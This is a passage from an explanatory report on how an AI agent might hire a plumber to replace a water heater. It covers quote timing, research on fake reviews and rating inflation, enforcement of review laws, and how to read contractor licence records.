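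Customers' enquiries are becoming automated as well. In July 2026, Yelp planned to add its Request a Quote feature to ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026). ChatGPT could then send an enquiry that Smart Lead Reply answers, and the two programs could arrange an appointment before the plumber had read any of the messages. This is close to the market that Bansal and colleagues simulated. If the customer's agent has a first-proposal bias, a plumber who bought the reply software gets the job over one who answers messages in the evening.

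An agent can recover some of the lost information by asking for something the software is unlikely to have. It could send a photo of the heater and ask which plumber would come, whether that plumber has looked at the photo and whether they can confirm the time. How quickly a person confirms the appointment is a better sign of availability than how quickly the first message arrives. Even if a firm's software can answer these questions, the agent gets a specific promise that it can pass on to the user and hold the firm to.

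### How long an agent should wait

The simplest remedy for first-proposal bias is for the agent to send all its enquiries at about the same time and accept no offer until a fixed period has passed. Google's AI already does something similar when it asks local businesses for prices. It emails the results to the user after about 30 minutes and leaves the booking to them. A 30-minute wait would have been too short for Plumber B, who took five hours to reply.

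The agent also needs a minimum number of quotes, since a window may close with only one offer inside it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that equally good plumbers charge anything between $1,200 and $1,800, with every price equally likely. On average, the lowest of *n* quotes is then

$$1200 + \frac{600}{n+1}$$

which is $1,500 for one quote, $1,400 for two, $1,350 for three and $1,300 for five. A second quote therefore saves $100 on average, a third saves $50 and a fifth only $20. If each enquiry costs a plumber a $60 lead fee, which customers end up paying for, a long list of quotes soon costs more than it saves. Three is a reasonable minimum for a job of this size, partly because with only A's and B's quotes the agent couldn't tell which of the two was unusual.

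To get three quotes, the agent will usually have to contact more than three firms. If 52% of calls reach a person, as the vendor Invoca estimates, and each of those calls produces a quote, an agent that calls five plumbers once has a 54% chance of getting at least three quotes. A second call to each firm that didn't answer raises the chance to 92%. The real improvement is probably smaller, since some firms rarely answer, but the agent should allow enough time for a second call at a different time of day.

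How long to wait depends on what waiting costs. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) sets out a rule by the economist Martin Weitzman for this kind of search. Each option that the buyer hasn't yet examined has an index, and the buyer keeps searching until the best offer so far beats the index of every remaining option. For a buyer who wants the lowest total cost, the index is the cost *z* at which the expected saving from one more quote just equals the cost *c* of getting it:

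$$E[\max(z - X,\,0)] = c$$

where *X* is the total cost that the next plumber might turn out to offer. The agent should stop once it has an offer below *z*.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 25% chance that Plumber A's work will lead to $4,000 of repairs. A's expected total cost is then $900 + 0.25 × $4,000 = $1,900. Suppose also that the next plumber's total cost is equally likely to be $1,200, $1,500 or $1,800. If the heater is only dripping into a bucket, waiting for the next quote costs the user perhaps $20 in inconvenience. The index is then $1,260, because at that price a one-in-three chance of saving $60 exactly offsets the $20 cost of waiting. A's expected cost of $1,900 is well above this, so the agent should wait. If the leak is ruining the floor and waiting costs $500, the index rises to $2,000 and the agent should hire A. An agent that looked only at the $900 quote would hire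 A in both cases.

The agent will rarely know these numbers well, so a simple rule is more practical. For an ordinary job, the agent should give a plumber no credit for speed beyond meeting the user's deadline. In an emergency, it can make speed a requirement, such as "a person confirms that a plumber will arrive within two hours", and then compare the firms that meet it on everything else. Either way, it should put the quotes in the same format and compare them together. It should then repeat the comparison with the quotes in a different order, because a model can favour an early option even when it receives all the options at once.

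If the agent waits, plumber A may give the slot to someone else, and if A is sound, the user could lose a saving of several hundred dollars. The user may also spend another day without hot water. Bansal and colleagues didn't test a waiting rule, so their work doesn't show how much of the lost utility it would recover.

In the water heater case, the user has a week and the leak is slow, so a window of 24 hours or a little more seems sensible. The agent can thank A for the quick quote, ask how long the price and appointment will stay available, and look up A's licence number while it waits for B and C. By the next day it has all three quotes and can compare them without giving A any credit for replying in two minutes.

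If the tank had burst, the agent should first tell the user to shut off the water supply to the heater, which takes a minute and may remove most of the urgency. If water kept escaping, B's five-hour reply would come too late, and A would be a reasonable choice once a person had confirmed the visit and the agent had looked up the licence. The agent could still hire A only to stop the leak and drain the tank, and get other quotes for the new heater.

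## The trade in fake reviews and what a star rating still shows

Plumber A has 4.8 stars from 40 reviews, and 30 of those reviews date from the last two months. Satisfied customers may have written them, or A may have bought them. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes black markets for Amazon and Google Maps reviews that operate openly, often through Facebook. In September 2026, Singapore's competition authority alleged that one provider had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses. The service included AI-written reviews, paid reviewers on Telegram and a dashboard for managing ratings, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026).

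An agent therefore can't assume that customers wrote the reviews it reads. But it would lose a lot of information by ignoring them, because few other signals show whether a plumber turns up on time and leaves the hot water working. How far it should trust a rating depends partly on which firms buy reviews, and the best evidence on that comes from Amazon.

### How sellers buy five-star reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". On a typical day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 active groups averaging 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon replaced them.

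A seller posts a photo of a product and asks for reviews. An interested member receives search words by private message, uses them to find the product on Amazon and pays the full price, so the sale looks ordinary. About ten days later, the member posts a five-star review, ideally a long one with photos, and the seller refunds the money through PayPal. For roughly 15% of products, the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24. Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product, even if they never opened the box.

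Between October 2019 and June 2020, the research assistants picked posts more or less at random and identified the products they advertised, about 1,500 in all. This is unusually direct evidence of cheating, since the sellers asked for the reviews in writing. It shows which products sellers were recruiting reviewers for and roughly when, but not which of a product's new reviews came from recruits.

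They also worked out when a fake review pays for itself. The seller loses the cost of making the product, Amazon's commission, sales tax and the PayPal fee. For products on which Amazon charges 8%, the number of extra honest sales that covers this loss is

$$Q = \frac{1.175 - \lambda}{\lambda - 0.08}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the price left after production costs. A $25 product that costs $15 to make needs 2.4 extra sales per fake review. One that costs $20 to make needs 8.1. If the cheaper-to-make product is also the worse one, the worse seller gains more from cheating, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires of a good signal.

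### What the bought reviews did to ratings and sales

After recruiting began, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Estimated sales went from about 16 units a week to about 20.

Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertising at the same time, so the extra sales might have had other causes. A sudden change at Amazon helped to separate these causes. In mid-March 2020, it deleted far more reviews than usual, and sellers who had just started recruiting gained almost no reviews. He and colleagues compared 74 of these sellers' products with 1,307 others, after matching the two groups on age, ratings and review counts. On Amazon's sales ranking, where 1 is the best seller, the 74 products' rank number went up by about 22%, so their sales kept falling. The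 other products' rank number went down by about 16%. The group of 74 is small, but the researchers got similar results when they changed the dates that defined it, and found no effect when they pretended the deletions had happened four weeks earlier or later.

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the weekly average rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks after sellers stopped buying reviews. Sales dropped and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when sellers began recruiting reviewers, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after recruiting ended. Products kept most of their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least those two months, so an agent that took its candidates from the top of a search page would still have been influenced by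 the earlier fake reviews.

At least on Amazon, the one-star reviews count against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews might do little harm. In a model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas (2006), good sellers can have the most to gain from buying fake reviews, much as a good new restaurant gains from advertising. Some of the angry customers may have been trying to pull an inflated average back down, as He and colleagues acknowledge, but even they had received something worse than they expected.

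An agent could not have identified these products by their ratings or review counts. When recruiting began, they averaged 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competing products, although earlier campaigns may have raised their average. The median product had 45 reviews and had been on sale for about five months, and only 94 of the roughly 1,500 were less than a month old. Almost none belonged to a well-known brand. Sales had typically been falling for several weeks before the seller began recruiting on Facebook.

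Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, after a median of 53 days and a mean of more than 100. If review sites for plumbers are similarly slow, many fakes among A's 30 recent reviews would still be online. The sites would have had more time to catch fakes among older reviews.

### What fake reviews cost customers

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, used a similar sample of about 1,500 products to estimate the harm. They surveyed shoppers experimentally to learn how common they think fake reviews are, modelled how shoppers choose, and simulated Amazon with and without the fakes. In the simulation, fake reviews led to a net loss for shoppers of about $0.24 per purchase, or 1% of the median price. Shoppers estimated fairly well how common fake reviews were but were poor at identifying which products used them.

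The loss is this small partly because prices adjust. The typical product with fake reviews costs $0.23 more than it would if there were no fake reviews, while the typical product without them costs $0.06 less, because honest sellers have to compete with inflated ratings. Distrust of ratings also pushes prices down. If shoppers remained suspicious in a market without fakes, they would be slightly better off, since good products would stand out less and sellers would compete more on price.

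In an online experiment that Gandhi and colleagues discuss, Akesson and colleagues (2022) estimated a much larger harm of $0.12 for every dollar spent. This estimate covers only the harm from choosing worse products, not changes in prices. It may be the better guide to home repair, where a customer can't send back a badly fitted flue, but neither study covered services.

The simulations also suggest that a platform has little financial reason to remove fake reviews. In them, Amazon loses a little revenue if it removes them all, and more if it does so quietly and shoppers stay suspicious. An agent shouldn't assume that the platform has judged a review genuine just because the review is still on the site.

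### Which restaurants cheat on Yelp

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied a local market, restaurants in the Boston area. Yelp's software had filtered out about 16% of their reviews as suspicious, and Luca and Zervas used those as a stand-in for fake ones. This measure is imperfect, because the software may filter out an honest customer's first review and may miss a fake from an account with a long history. So the researchers also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting operation trying to buy reviews, and found similar patterns.

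Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious five-star reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, whose customers already know what to expect, had fewer suspicious five-star reviews. Restaurants with close competitors received more suspicious bad reviews, presumably from those competitors.

This looks different from Amazon, where the cheating products had slightly better ratings than their rivals. Part of the difference may come from how the studies identified cheating. The Yelp study used a filter, which catches the clumsy fakes, while the Amazon study used Facebook groups, which reveal everyone who posts in them. But businesses in both markets tended to cheat when they were in trouble, after falling sales on Amazon and after bad reviews on Yelp. Plumbing resembles the restaurant market in that most firms are small, independent and close to their competitors.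 An agent has more reason to suspect a run of five-star reviews if it began just after a serious complaint.

### Fake plumbers and locksmiths on Google Maps

In home services, the business itself may be fake. *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 100,000 listings that Google had suspended for abuse. Locksmiths, plumbers, electricians and similar on-call trades made up 40.3% of them, The Paypers reported. A customer who calls such a listing reaches a call centre operator who pretends to work for the local firm and sends an unaccredited contractor. According to UC San Diego, where several of the researchers worked, the scammers used fake locations to appear close to the person searching. An agent that ranks plumbers by distance would therefore favour these fake listings.

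Google (2017) reported from the same study that fewer than 0.5% of local searches led to a fake listing. This figure is a poor guide to searches for a plumber, because it covers every kind of local search, including searches for restaurants and shops. Contractors account for two-fifths of the fake listings. If they also account for two-fifths of the searches that lead to fakes, but only 2% of all local searches (a made-up share), then as many as one contractor search in ten would lead to a fake listing. Google's figure also leaves out fake listings that the company never caught.

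A 2019 *Wall Street Journal* investigation found a far worse problem. Of the top 20 Google results for plumbers in New York City, 13 had false addresses, according to techyes' *Google Maps has a fake business listing problem*. Only two of the 20 were real businesses that followed Google's guidelines. But a plumber who works from a van and parks it at home may invent a central address to appear in more searches and still do sound work. The investigation is also seven years old and covers one trade in one city, so an agent can't use it to judge how many listings are false now.

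Neither investigation measured fake reviews of tradespeople, and there is much less direct evidence about them than about fake reviews on Amazon. An agent should still confirm that a firm exists at its stated address before giving its rating any weight.

### Why honest ratings are almost all high

Even if every review came from a real customer, ratings would be less informative than they look, because most would be close to five stars.

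Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden tracked ratings on an online labour market for several years in *Reputation Inflation* (2022). Public ratings rose steadily, and better work could not explain most of the rise. The platform had also begun asking employers for private feedback that the worker would not see, and this feedback did not rise with the public scores. When the platform later began showing future employers a summary of the private feedback, that feedback rose too. Employers apparently didn't want to damage a worker's prospects. As more of them gave five stars, anything less became more damaging, so the pressure to give five increased.

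A customer who has had a plumber in the kitchen for three hours probably feels this pressure more strongly than someone who hired a stranger online, partly because the plumber knows where the customer lives.

Many unhappy customers leave no review. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) found that the median seller on eBay had 100% positive feedback. They therefore divided each seller's positive reviews by all of its transactions, reviewed or not. Suppose two plumbers each have 95 good reviews and 5 bad ones, but the first has done 200 jobs and the second 400. Both have 95% positive reviews, but the first scores 47.5% on this measure and the second about 24%. In an experiment, eBay moved sellers with better scores on this measure higher in some buyers' search results, and those buyers were more likely to return to eBay.

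An agent rarely knows how many jobs a plumber has done, but a company that runs a booking platform does, so it can work out what share of them led to a good review. In home repair, this measure is skewed by reminders, because a plumber who sends every customer three will score better than one who sends none. Neither reviews nor a lack of them can reveal a fault that customers can't see, such as a flue that draws badly.

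When nearly every firm has between 4.5 and 5 stars, small differences mean almost nothing. A's lead over B, 4.8 to 4.7, amounts to one customer giving A five stars instead of one, because a tenth of a star across A's 40 reviews is four stars in total. A low rating is more informative. Customers are reluctant to give bad ratings and rarely bother to, so a plumber with 3.6 stars from 80 reviews has probably disappointed many people, unless a rival wrote some of the reviews.

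### Whether an agent can recognise a fake by reading it

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) mixed real product reviews with fake ones written by a language model and asked people to tell them apart. People were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models did as badly or worse.

If people were equally likely to misjudge fake and real reviews, 50.8% accuracy would mean that they called 50.8% of fake reviews and 49.2% of real reviews fake. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.03, so if a review had a 50% chance of being fake, a person calling it fake would raise that chance to 50.8%.

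People were too suspicious of praise and tended to fall for fake negative reviews, while models tended to classify reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. An agent that used such a model as a filter would let most fakes through. The models in this study date from 2025 at the latest. Newer ones may be better at detection, but the models that write the fakes have improved as well. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained specially for the task did well, and other work in which detectors failed on text from an unknown model.

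A review's length, for example, can mislead. Yelp was less likely to filter out longer reviews, but the reviews Amazon deleted were longer than those it kept and had more photos, because sellers had asked for long reviews with photos. Hollenbeck told Nautilus, in *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, that the writers are paid to get past Amazon's filter, so they write reviews that look authentic.

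Even a perfect detector of AI writing wouldn't reliably identify fake reviews, because an honest customer may ask an AI model to tidy up notes about a new water heater, and a paid reviewer may type a false review by hand. The agent needs to know whether the reviewer hired the plumber, which the wording can't establish. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase.

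### What the law forbids and how often anyone enforces it

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has prohibited fake reviews, reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience, and reviews by insiders or relatives who don't disclose the connection, according to Inside Privacy. The rule also bars businesses from offering a refund, discount or free product on condition that the review is positive, according to Mondaq. That ban covers the Facebook deals that He and colleagues observed. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation in late 2025, and Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) still listed that amount in October 2026.

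The FTC took more than a year to act publicly on the rule. On 22 December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies, which it didn't name. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) calls this the agency's first coordinated public warning action under the rule. Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the letters drew on consumer complaints and information from the companies, and that they do not establish that anyone broke the rule.

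Two larger cases followed in late 2026. In October, a federal court halted the operations of Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of using deceptive reviews and other tactics to defraud people who sought help with sextortion. In November, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle several claims, including that it suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. Reviews were only one of several allegations in each case, and neither company is a home repair business.

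In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company without going to court first. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the authority had opened 20 investigations under its new consumer powers, and that since April 2026 it had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. Those figures cover all kinds of consumer law. The six companies it had begun to investigate in that time include two airlines, a car park operator and a driving school, but no review site or repair firm.

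Large penalties deter a small plumber only if there is a realistic chance of paying them. If A had bought 30 reviews and the FTC counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.6 million. If the reviews brought in ten extra jobs at $400 profit each, the expected penalty would exceed the $4,000 gain only if A's chance of paying the full amount were above about 1 in 400. With so few public cases, most local firms could reasonably guess that their chance is lower. An agent therefore shouldn't assume that a ban on fake reviews makes them rare.

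### What Plumber A's rating may conceal

A's 40 reviews with an average of 4.8 add up to 192 stars. If A bought all 30 recent reviews and each gave five stars, they account for 150, which leaves 42 stars for the other ten reviews:

$$\frac{40 \times 4.8 - 30 \times 5}{40 - 30} = \frac{42}{10} = 4.2$$

Because the site rounds the average, the true figure could be anywhere from 4.0 to 4.4. If A bought only some of the recent reviews, the others have a higher average:

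| Five-star reviews bought | Average of the remaining reviews |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 4.73 |
| 20 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 4.2 |

An average rating of 4.2 from ten reviews is not strong evidence of bad work, since eight five-star reviews and two one-star reviews would produce it. The agent can read all ten in a few seconds, and it matters a lot whether the unhappy customers complained about a late arrival or a leak that came back.

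B would find it much harder to improve its rating by buying reviews. A firm with ten reviews and 4.2 stars needs 30 bought reviews to reach 4.8. B, with 180 reviews and 4.7 stars, would need 90 to gain a tenth of a star. A large number of reviews therefore makes a rating harder to raise quickly by buying more, but it doesn't prove that the firm never bought any. On Amazon, a quarter of the products whose sellers bought reviews had at least 167 reviews when He and colleagues first saw those sellers recruiting reviewers.

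A's burst of reviews may also have an innocent cause. Many firms text every customer to ask for a review, and a plumber who has just started doing this will see a sudden jump. A cold week that breaks pipes all over town can have the same effect. Suppose, for illustration, that one plumber in ten buys reviews, and that a burst like A's appears for 60% of those who buy and 15% of those who don't. The burst is then four times as likely if A buys reviews, which raises the odds that A does from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%.

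The agent can refine this estimate by working out how many jobs the reviews imply. If one customer in ten writes a review, 30 reviews in two months mean about 300 jobs, or seven every working day, which is too many for a plumber working alone. If A hands customers a phone at the door and half of them write something, 60 jobs would produce the same 30 reviews. The agent could ask A how many plumbers it employs and how it collects reviews. A could easily give false answers, but the agent can compare the size of the workforce with other records.

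### Which features of reviews are hardest to fake

**The age and spread of reviews** are the hardest signals to fake because the review site sets the dates, so nobody can backdate a review. B's 180 reviews over six years come to two or three a month, a believable rate for a small firm. A cheat could build such a history only by buying reviews for years or by taking over an old business and its page. The agent can check for a takeover by seeing whether the older reviews mention the same owner and trade.

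**Proof of a transaction** comes next, provided the transaction was large. Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label did little to stop fakes. 98% of the reviews Amazon deleted had it, compared with 96% of those it kept. To get the label on a fake review, an Amazon seller has to give away the product and cover the fees and sales tax. A plumber can book a false job through a platform, pay for it and do no work. If the platform and the card company take 13% and the reviewer wants $10, a fake review costs about $20 for an $80 call-out and $127 for a $900 water heater. Thirty fake reviews cost about $610 for call-outs or $3,800 for water heaters. So a verified review of a large job deserves more weight, if the site shows what the customer paid.

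**Agreement across independent sites** takes more work to fake than good reviews on one site, since each site has its own accounts and its own filter. At $10 a review, 30 reviews on each of three sites cost $900, so this signal is a little harder to fake than proof of small transactions. The agent should look at whether the sites agree over several years. It must also check that they are independent, because some sites republish each other's reviews, and AI models can mistake copies of one report for separate evidence.

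Specific complaints are the easiest to fake, because a rival can invent one in a minute and AI can supply the details. But they are unlikely to be the plumber's own fakes, since the plumber has no reason to invent them. On Amazon, the one-star reviews that followed a campaign to recruit fake reviewers focused more on product quality than other one-star reviews did. The most useful complaints contain something the agent can check elsewhere. It can't check "terrible service," but it can compare "They never got a permit for the heater on Elm Street" with the city's permit records.

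Rivals have more reason to attack each other in plumbing than on Amazon. "The Market for Fake Reviews" gives two reasons to expect few fake bad reviews on Amazon: an attacker has to buy the competitor's product at full price, and the benefit is spread over many other sellers. On a site that doesn't ask for proof of a job, a rival can post a false complaint about a plumber for free, and in a small town that rival may win a good share of the lost customers. An agent should treat a sudden run of one-star reviews as cautiously as a run of five-star ones.

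An agent should also avoid penalizing a firm for a suspicious burst of reviews. If agents rejected every plumber whose reviews arrived too quickly, a plumber could get a competitor rejected by buying it five-star reviews. It is safer to ignore the burst and judge the firm on the rest of the evidence. If the firm bought the reviews, it gains nothing from them, and if a rival bought them, the rival has wasted its money. If the reviews are genuine, the firm loses some credit it had earned but can still be chosen.

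The agent still has to compare averages based on very different numbers of reviews. A common remedy is to add some imaginary average reviews to each firm, which change the score a lot when a firm has few reviews and very little when it has many. Suppose the average plumber in town has 4.6 stars and the agent adds ten reviews at that level. Plumber A then has 4.76 stars, B has 4.69 and C, whose perfect score came from six people, has 4.75. The adjustment corrects for small numbers of reviews but not for bought ones, so A still comes out first. If the agent leaves out A's burst of reviews before adjusting, A drops to 4.4. The gap between B and C is too small to choose between them, and A's lower score is a reason to check its other claims, starting with the licence number on its website.

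## Licence records on a home-improvement platform

The agent has read the licensing board's entries for plumbers B and C, but has not yet looked up the licence number that plumber A prints on its website. Most customers would pay little attention to this difference. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with records from a large US platform where customers post home-improvement jobs and professionals bid for them. It also tests whether customers are more satisfied where licensing rules are stricter.

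### How a delay reveals what a badge is worth

Each bid on the platform comes with a price, the professional's reviews and, in some cases, a badge for a verified licence. To get the badge, a professional uploads proof of a state licence, which the platform checks. A simple comparison of bids with and without badges would be misleading, because professionals who choose to upload a licence may also write better messages or do neater work, and customers may hire them for those reasons.

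The delay between the upload and the check gets around this problem, because during it the professional already holds the licence and has decided to upload it, but customers can't see a badge. Farronato and colleagues compared bids that the same professional made in the weeks before and after the check, accounting for differences between jobs. If customers valued the badge, professionals should have started to win more jobs when it appeared. This reasoning fails if something else changed at the same time, but the researchers found no rise in hiring just before the check and no change in what the professionals charged.

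The data cover eight months of 2015 and about 1.9 million bids. The median bid was $199 and came from someone with four reviews and a 4.9-star rating. About 12% of bids came from professionals with a verified licence, and 7% led to a recorded hire.

Hiring didn't detectably change after the badge appeared. The estimate doesn't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would matter when only 7% of bids succeed. But the same method easily detected the effect of a professional's first review, which usually gave five stars. The hiring rate rose by 2.8 points around that review, and by 10 points in a smaller sample with a higher hiring rate, where the timing of the customer's decision was known more exactly.

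Farronato and colleagues also ran seven regressions that controlled for prices and ratings. The estimated effect of the badge was below 0.4 points in five of them and about 1.5 points, with wide margins of error, in the other two. Even a 1.5-point effect would only match that of taking a few dollars off a $200 job or adding 0.06 of a star to the rating, because customers responded so strongly to prices and ratings.

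These results cover only the badge, and customers may have learned of a licence in other ways, such as from the professional's message. Many of the jobs were also too small to need a licence. In California, general contractors could at the time work without one on jobs under $500. The researchers found no sign that customers cared more about the badge on expensive jobs or in states with strict rules, but customers did value it more when both licensed and unlicensed professionals bid on a job. An agent that lists each plumber's licence status next to the price might therefore get its user to consider licence status.

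### Who checks a licence before hiring

The researchers also surveyed 5,219 people across the United States who had hired someone for home improvement in the past year. When asked for up to three reasons for their choice, half mentioned price, 13% mentioned reviews, and fewer than 40 people (under 1%) mentioned a licence.

Yet 61% said they knew their provider was licensed. Of these, 52% had found out only when they signed the contract, and 33% had heard it from the provider. Just 6% had looked at a government website, or about 4% of everyone in the survey. Most of the customers who said they knew had therefore relied on the provider or the provider's paperwork.

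NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses* (2020) gives two possible explanations for this lack of interest. Customers may think licences are unimportant, or they may assume that everyone who bids complies with the law, as airline passengers assume that their pilot is licensed. The survey fits the second explanation fairly well, since 53% of respondents supported licensing rules and only 16% opposed them, while 37% didn't know whether their own job required a licensed provider.

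Professionals on this platform chose whether to submit a licence. In 2018, Farronato and colleagues collected 79,111 profiles from the site. Among 576 plumbers, 28% mentioned a licence in their profile and 19% had one that the platform had verified. The researchers had difficulty looking up some of the licences that professionals had mentioned, because the names didn't match, the licence had expired, or it was for a different kind of work.

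Customers who assume that someone else has checked will ignore even a very informative licence, so customers' indifference to licences doesn't show that licences are uninformative. An agent that learned from customers' choices would ignore licences too, which is one reason those choices are a poor standard for agents.

### Stricter rules brought higher prices but not happier customers

In the second half of the study, Farronato and colleagues scored how strict the licensing rules were for each occupation in each state, based on fees, exams, minimum age, education and experience. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers scored about one standard deviation above the average. Plumbers there had to be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years of experience. Massachusetts' rules for painting contractors scored about one standard deviation below the average and only required them to pay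 $250.

Across roughly 920,000 requests, an increase of one standard deviation in the strictness of licensing rules went with 2.2% fewer quotes and 3.2% higher prices paid. For jobs with a predicted price above $1,000, the estimated price rise was 21.4%. Customers were no more likely to leave five stars or to use the platform again under stricter rules. About 48% of hires led to a five-star review, and the data rule out an improvement of much more than one percentage point. Stricter rules may have brought more five-star reviews for jobs above $1,000, but the evidence is weak and the result could easily be due to chance.

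Farronato and colleagues described their findings on customers' choices more cautiously over time. In the 2019 draft, they wrote that consumers "do not value" a verified licence. In the 2020 version, they described a licence as unimportant relative to ratings and prices. In the published version (2024), they say only that demand responds more to reviews than to licences, and they report some evidence that customers treat the two as substitutes. If that is right, a licence matters most for tradespeople with few reviews, such as Plumber C.

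The published version also uses more data, and the main results hold up. Its online appendix, by Farronato and colleagues, covers about 4.5 million bids in the analysis of hiring and tracks the effect of the badge day by day instead of week by week. However, only about 3% of the requests in that analysis were for plumbers. Farronato and colleagues also note in the paper's accompanying files that the platform's records are confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis on them.

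### Dangers that satisfaction scores miss

Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that reviews and repeat business are noisy measures of quality. They give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures, which the customer may discover only when it is too late to leave a review. A customer may also discover too late that a flue draws badly.

Rare dangers would be hard to detect in these data even if customers noticed them. Suppose that lax rules lead to a dangerous fault in one water heater installation in 1,000 and that strict rules halve the risk. If every affected customer noticed the fault and withheld a five-star review, the share of five-star reviews would change by only 0.05 percentage points, too little for the study to detect. But if each fault did $500,000 of harm on average, the stricter rules would be worth $250 per installation.

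The comparison between states shows how customers fare under stricter or looser licensing rules. It doesn't measure whether a licensed plumber does better work than an unlicensed one in the same town, which is what the agent needs to establish. Even if Rhode Island's fifth year of required experience adds nothing, a plumber there who works without any licence may still be a bad choice.

### Whether licensing protects customers or keeps out competitors

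The argument for licensing is strongest when customers can't judge the work. A legal minimum keeps out some of the worst plumbers, so customers can hire with more confidence. The main objection is that exams and fees also keep out people who would have done good work, which lets the remaining firms charge more. Established contractors benefit from this, and they often sit on the boards that regulate the trade, including five of the 15 seats in California.

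Later evidence from online platforms mostly supports the objection. Cato Institute's *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* describes a study of more than 20 million customer searches for home services. Professionals accepted fewer of the jobs on offer when the task required a licence. After New Jersey began licensing pool contractors in 2019, customers there found it harder to hire a pool contractor than customers in other states did. The researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023), say that three earlier platform studies, including one of Uber drivers, found that licensing raised prices but not customers' ratings or measured safety.

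A shortage of licensed workers can be dangerous if people put off repairs or do the work themselves. In *Occupational Restrictions and the Quality of Service Received* (1981), Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston found more accidental electrocutions in states with fewer electricians per person.

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* supports licensing. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) examined US midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that fewer mothers died where midwives needed a licence. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) found mixed results for modern occupations. Customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work made up for most of the higher prices, but workers and customers together were still worse off.

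The midwifery study shows that licensing can prevent serious harm, but many midwives at that time had little formal training, whereas a plumber today may have learned the trade well without passing a state exam. Plumbing also has another safeguard, because an inspector checks the installed heater when the job needs a permit. That inspection is more direct evidence of a safe flue than any exam the plumber has passed.

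On balance, the case for stricter licensing rules looks weak for most home repairs. The case for an agent to check licences is much stronger, because it depends on who works without one. Where the law requires a licence, the unlicensed group includes people who failed the exam, lost their licence or want to avoid oversight. The lack of a licence is therefore a serious warning, although having one is only a weak recommendation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 95 of every 100 sound plumbers and 70 of every 100 unsound ones have the required licence. If a plumber has an even chance of being sound, finding a licence raises that chance to only 58% (a likelihood ratio of 95/70, or about 1.4), while finding none lowers it to 14% (a ratio of 5/30, or about 0.17).

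Customers of an unlicensed contractor also lose protection if the job goes wrong, even if the contractor is as skilled as a licensed one. California contractors must give customers a notice, printed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 7030*, which explains that the licensing board may be unable to help with a complaint about an unlicensed contractor. The customer may have to sue, and may be liable if the contractor or a worker gets hurt on the job.

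### How to read a licence record

Suppose the water heater is in California, where the Contractors State License Board (CSLB) runs a public register of contractors. CSLB's *Welcome to the Contractors State License Board* lists 231,261 active licences and 54,335 inactive ones. Nearly one in five of these licences therefore doesn't currently allow its holder to take on work, so it isn't enough for the agent to find A's number on the register.

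| Entry | What the agent should check | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and phone number | They match the quote and the website | Who will come to the house |
| Status | The licence is active today | How well the firm works |
| Classification | It covers this job | Whether the plumber knows this kind of heater |
| Bond | It is in force | How much of it other customers will claim |
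| Workers' compensation | The firm has a policy, or an exemption that fits its size | Whether a claimed exemption is honest |
| Discipline | There are no citations, accusations or disclosed complaints | What the board may not disclose |
| Expiry date | It falls after the planned job | Whether the board will suspend the licence before then |

An agent that checks only whether a licence is "Active" can easily overlook its classification, and could choose a licensed painter to connect a gas line. Installing a tankless water heater, for example, requires a class C-36 (plumbing) licence, according to AskBaily's *How to verify a California contractor's license in 2026 (3-minute guide)*.

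According to SiteVetter, California contractors must have a bond of at least $25,000. The same bond has to cover all of a firm's customers, so if ten of them each have a valid claim for $5,000, a $25,000 bond covers only half of what they are owed. The bond also doesn't replace liability insurance, which would pay for damage such as a flooded floor. California doesn't require most contractors to have that insurance, so the agent should ask for the insurer's name and policy number and confirm the policy with the insurer.

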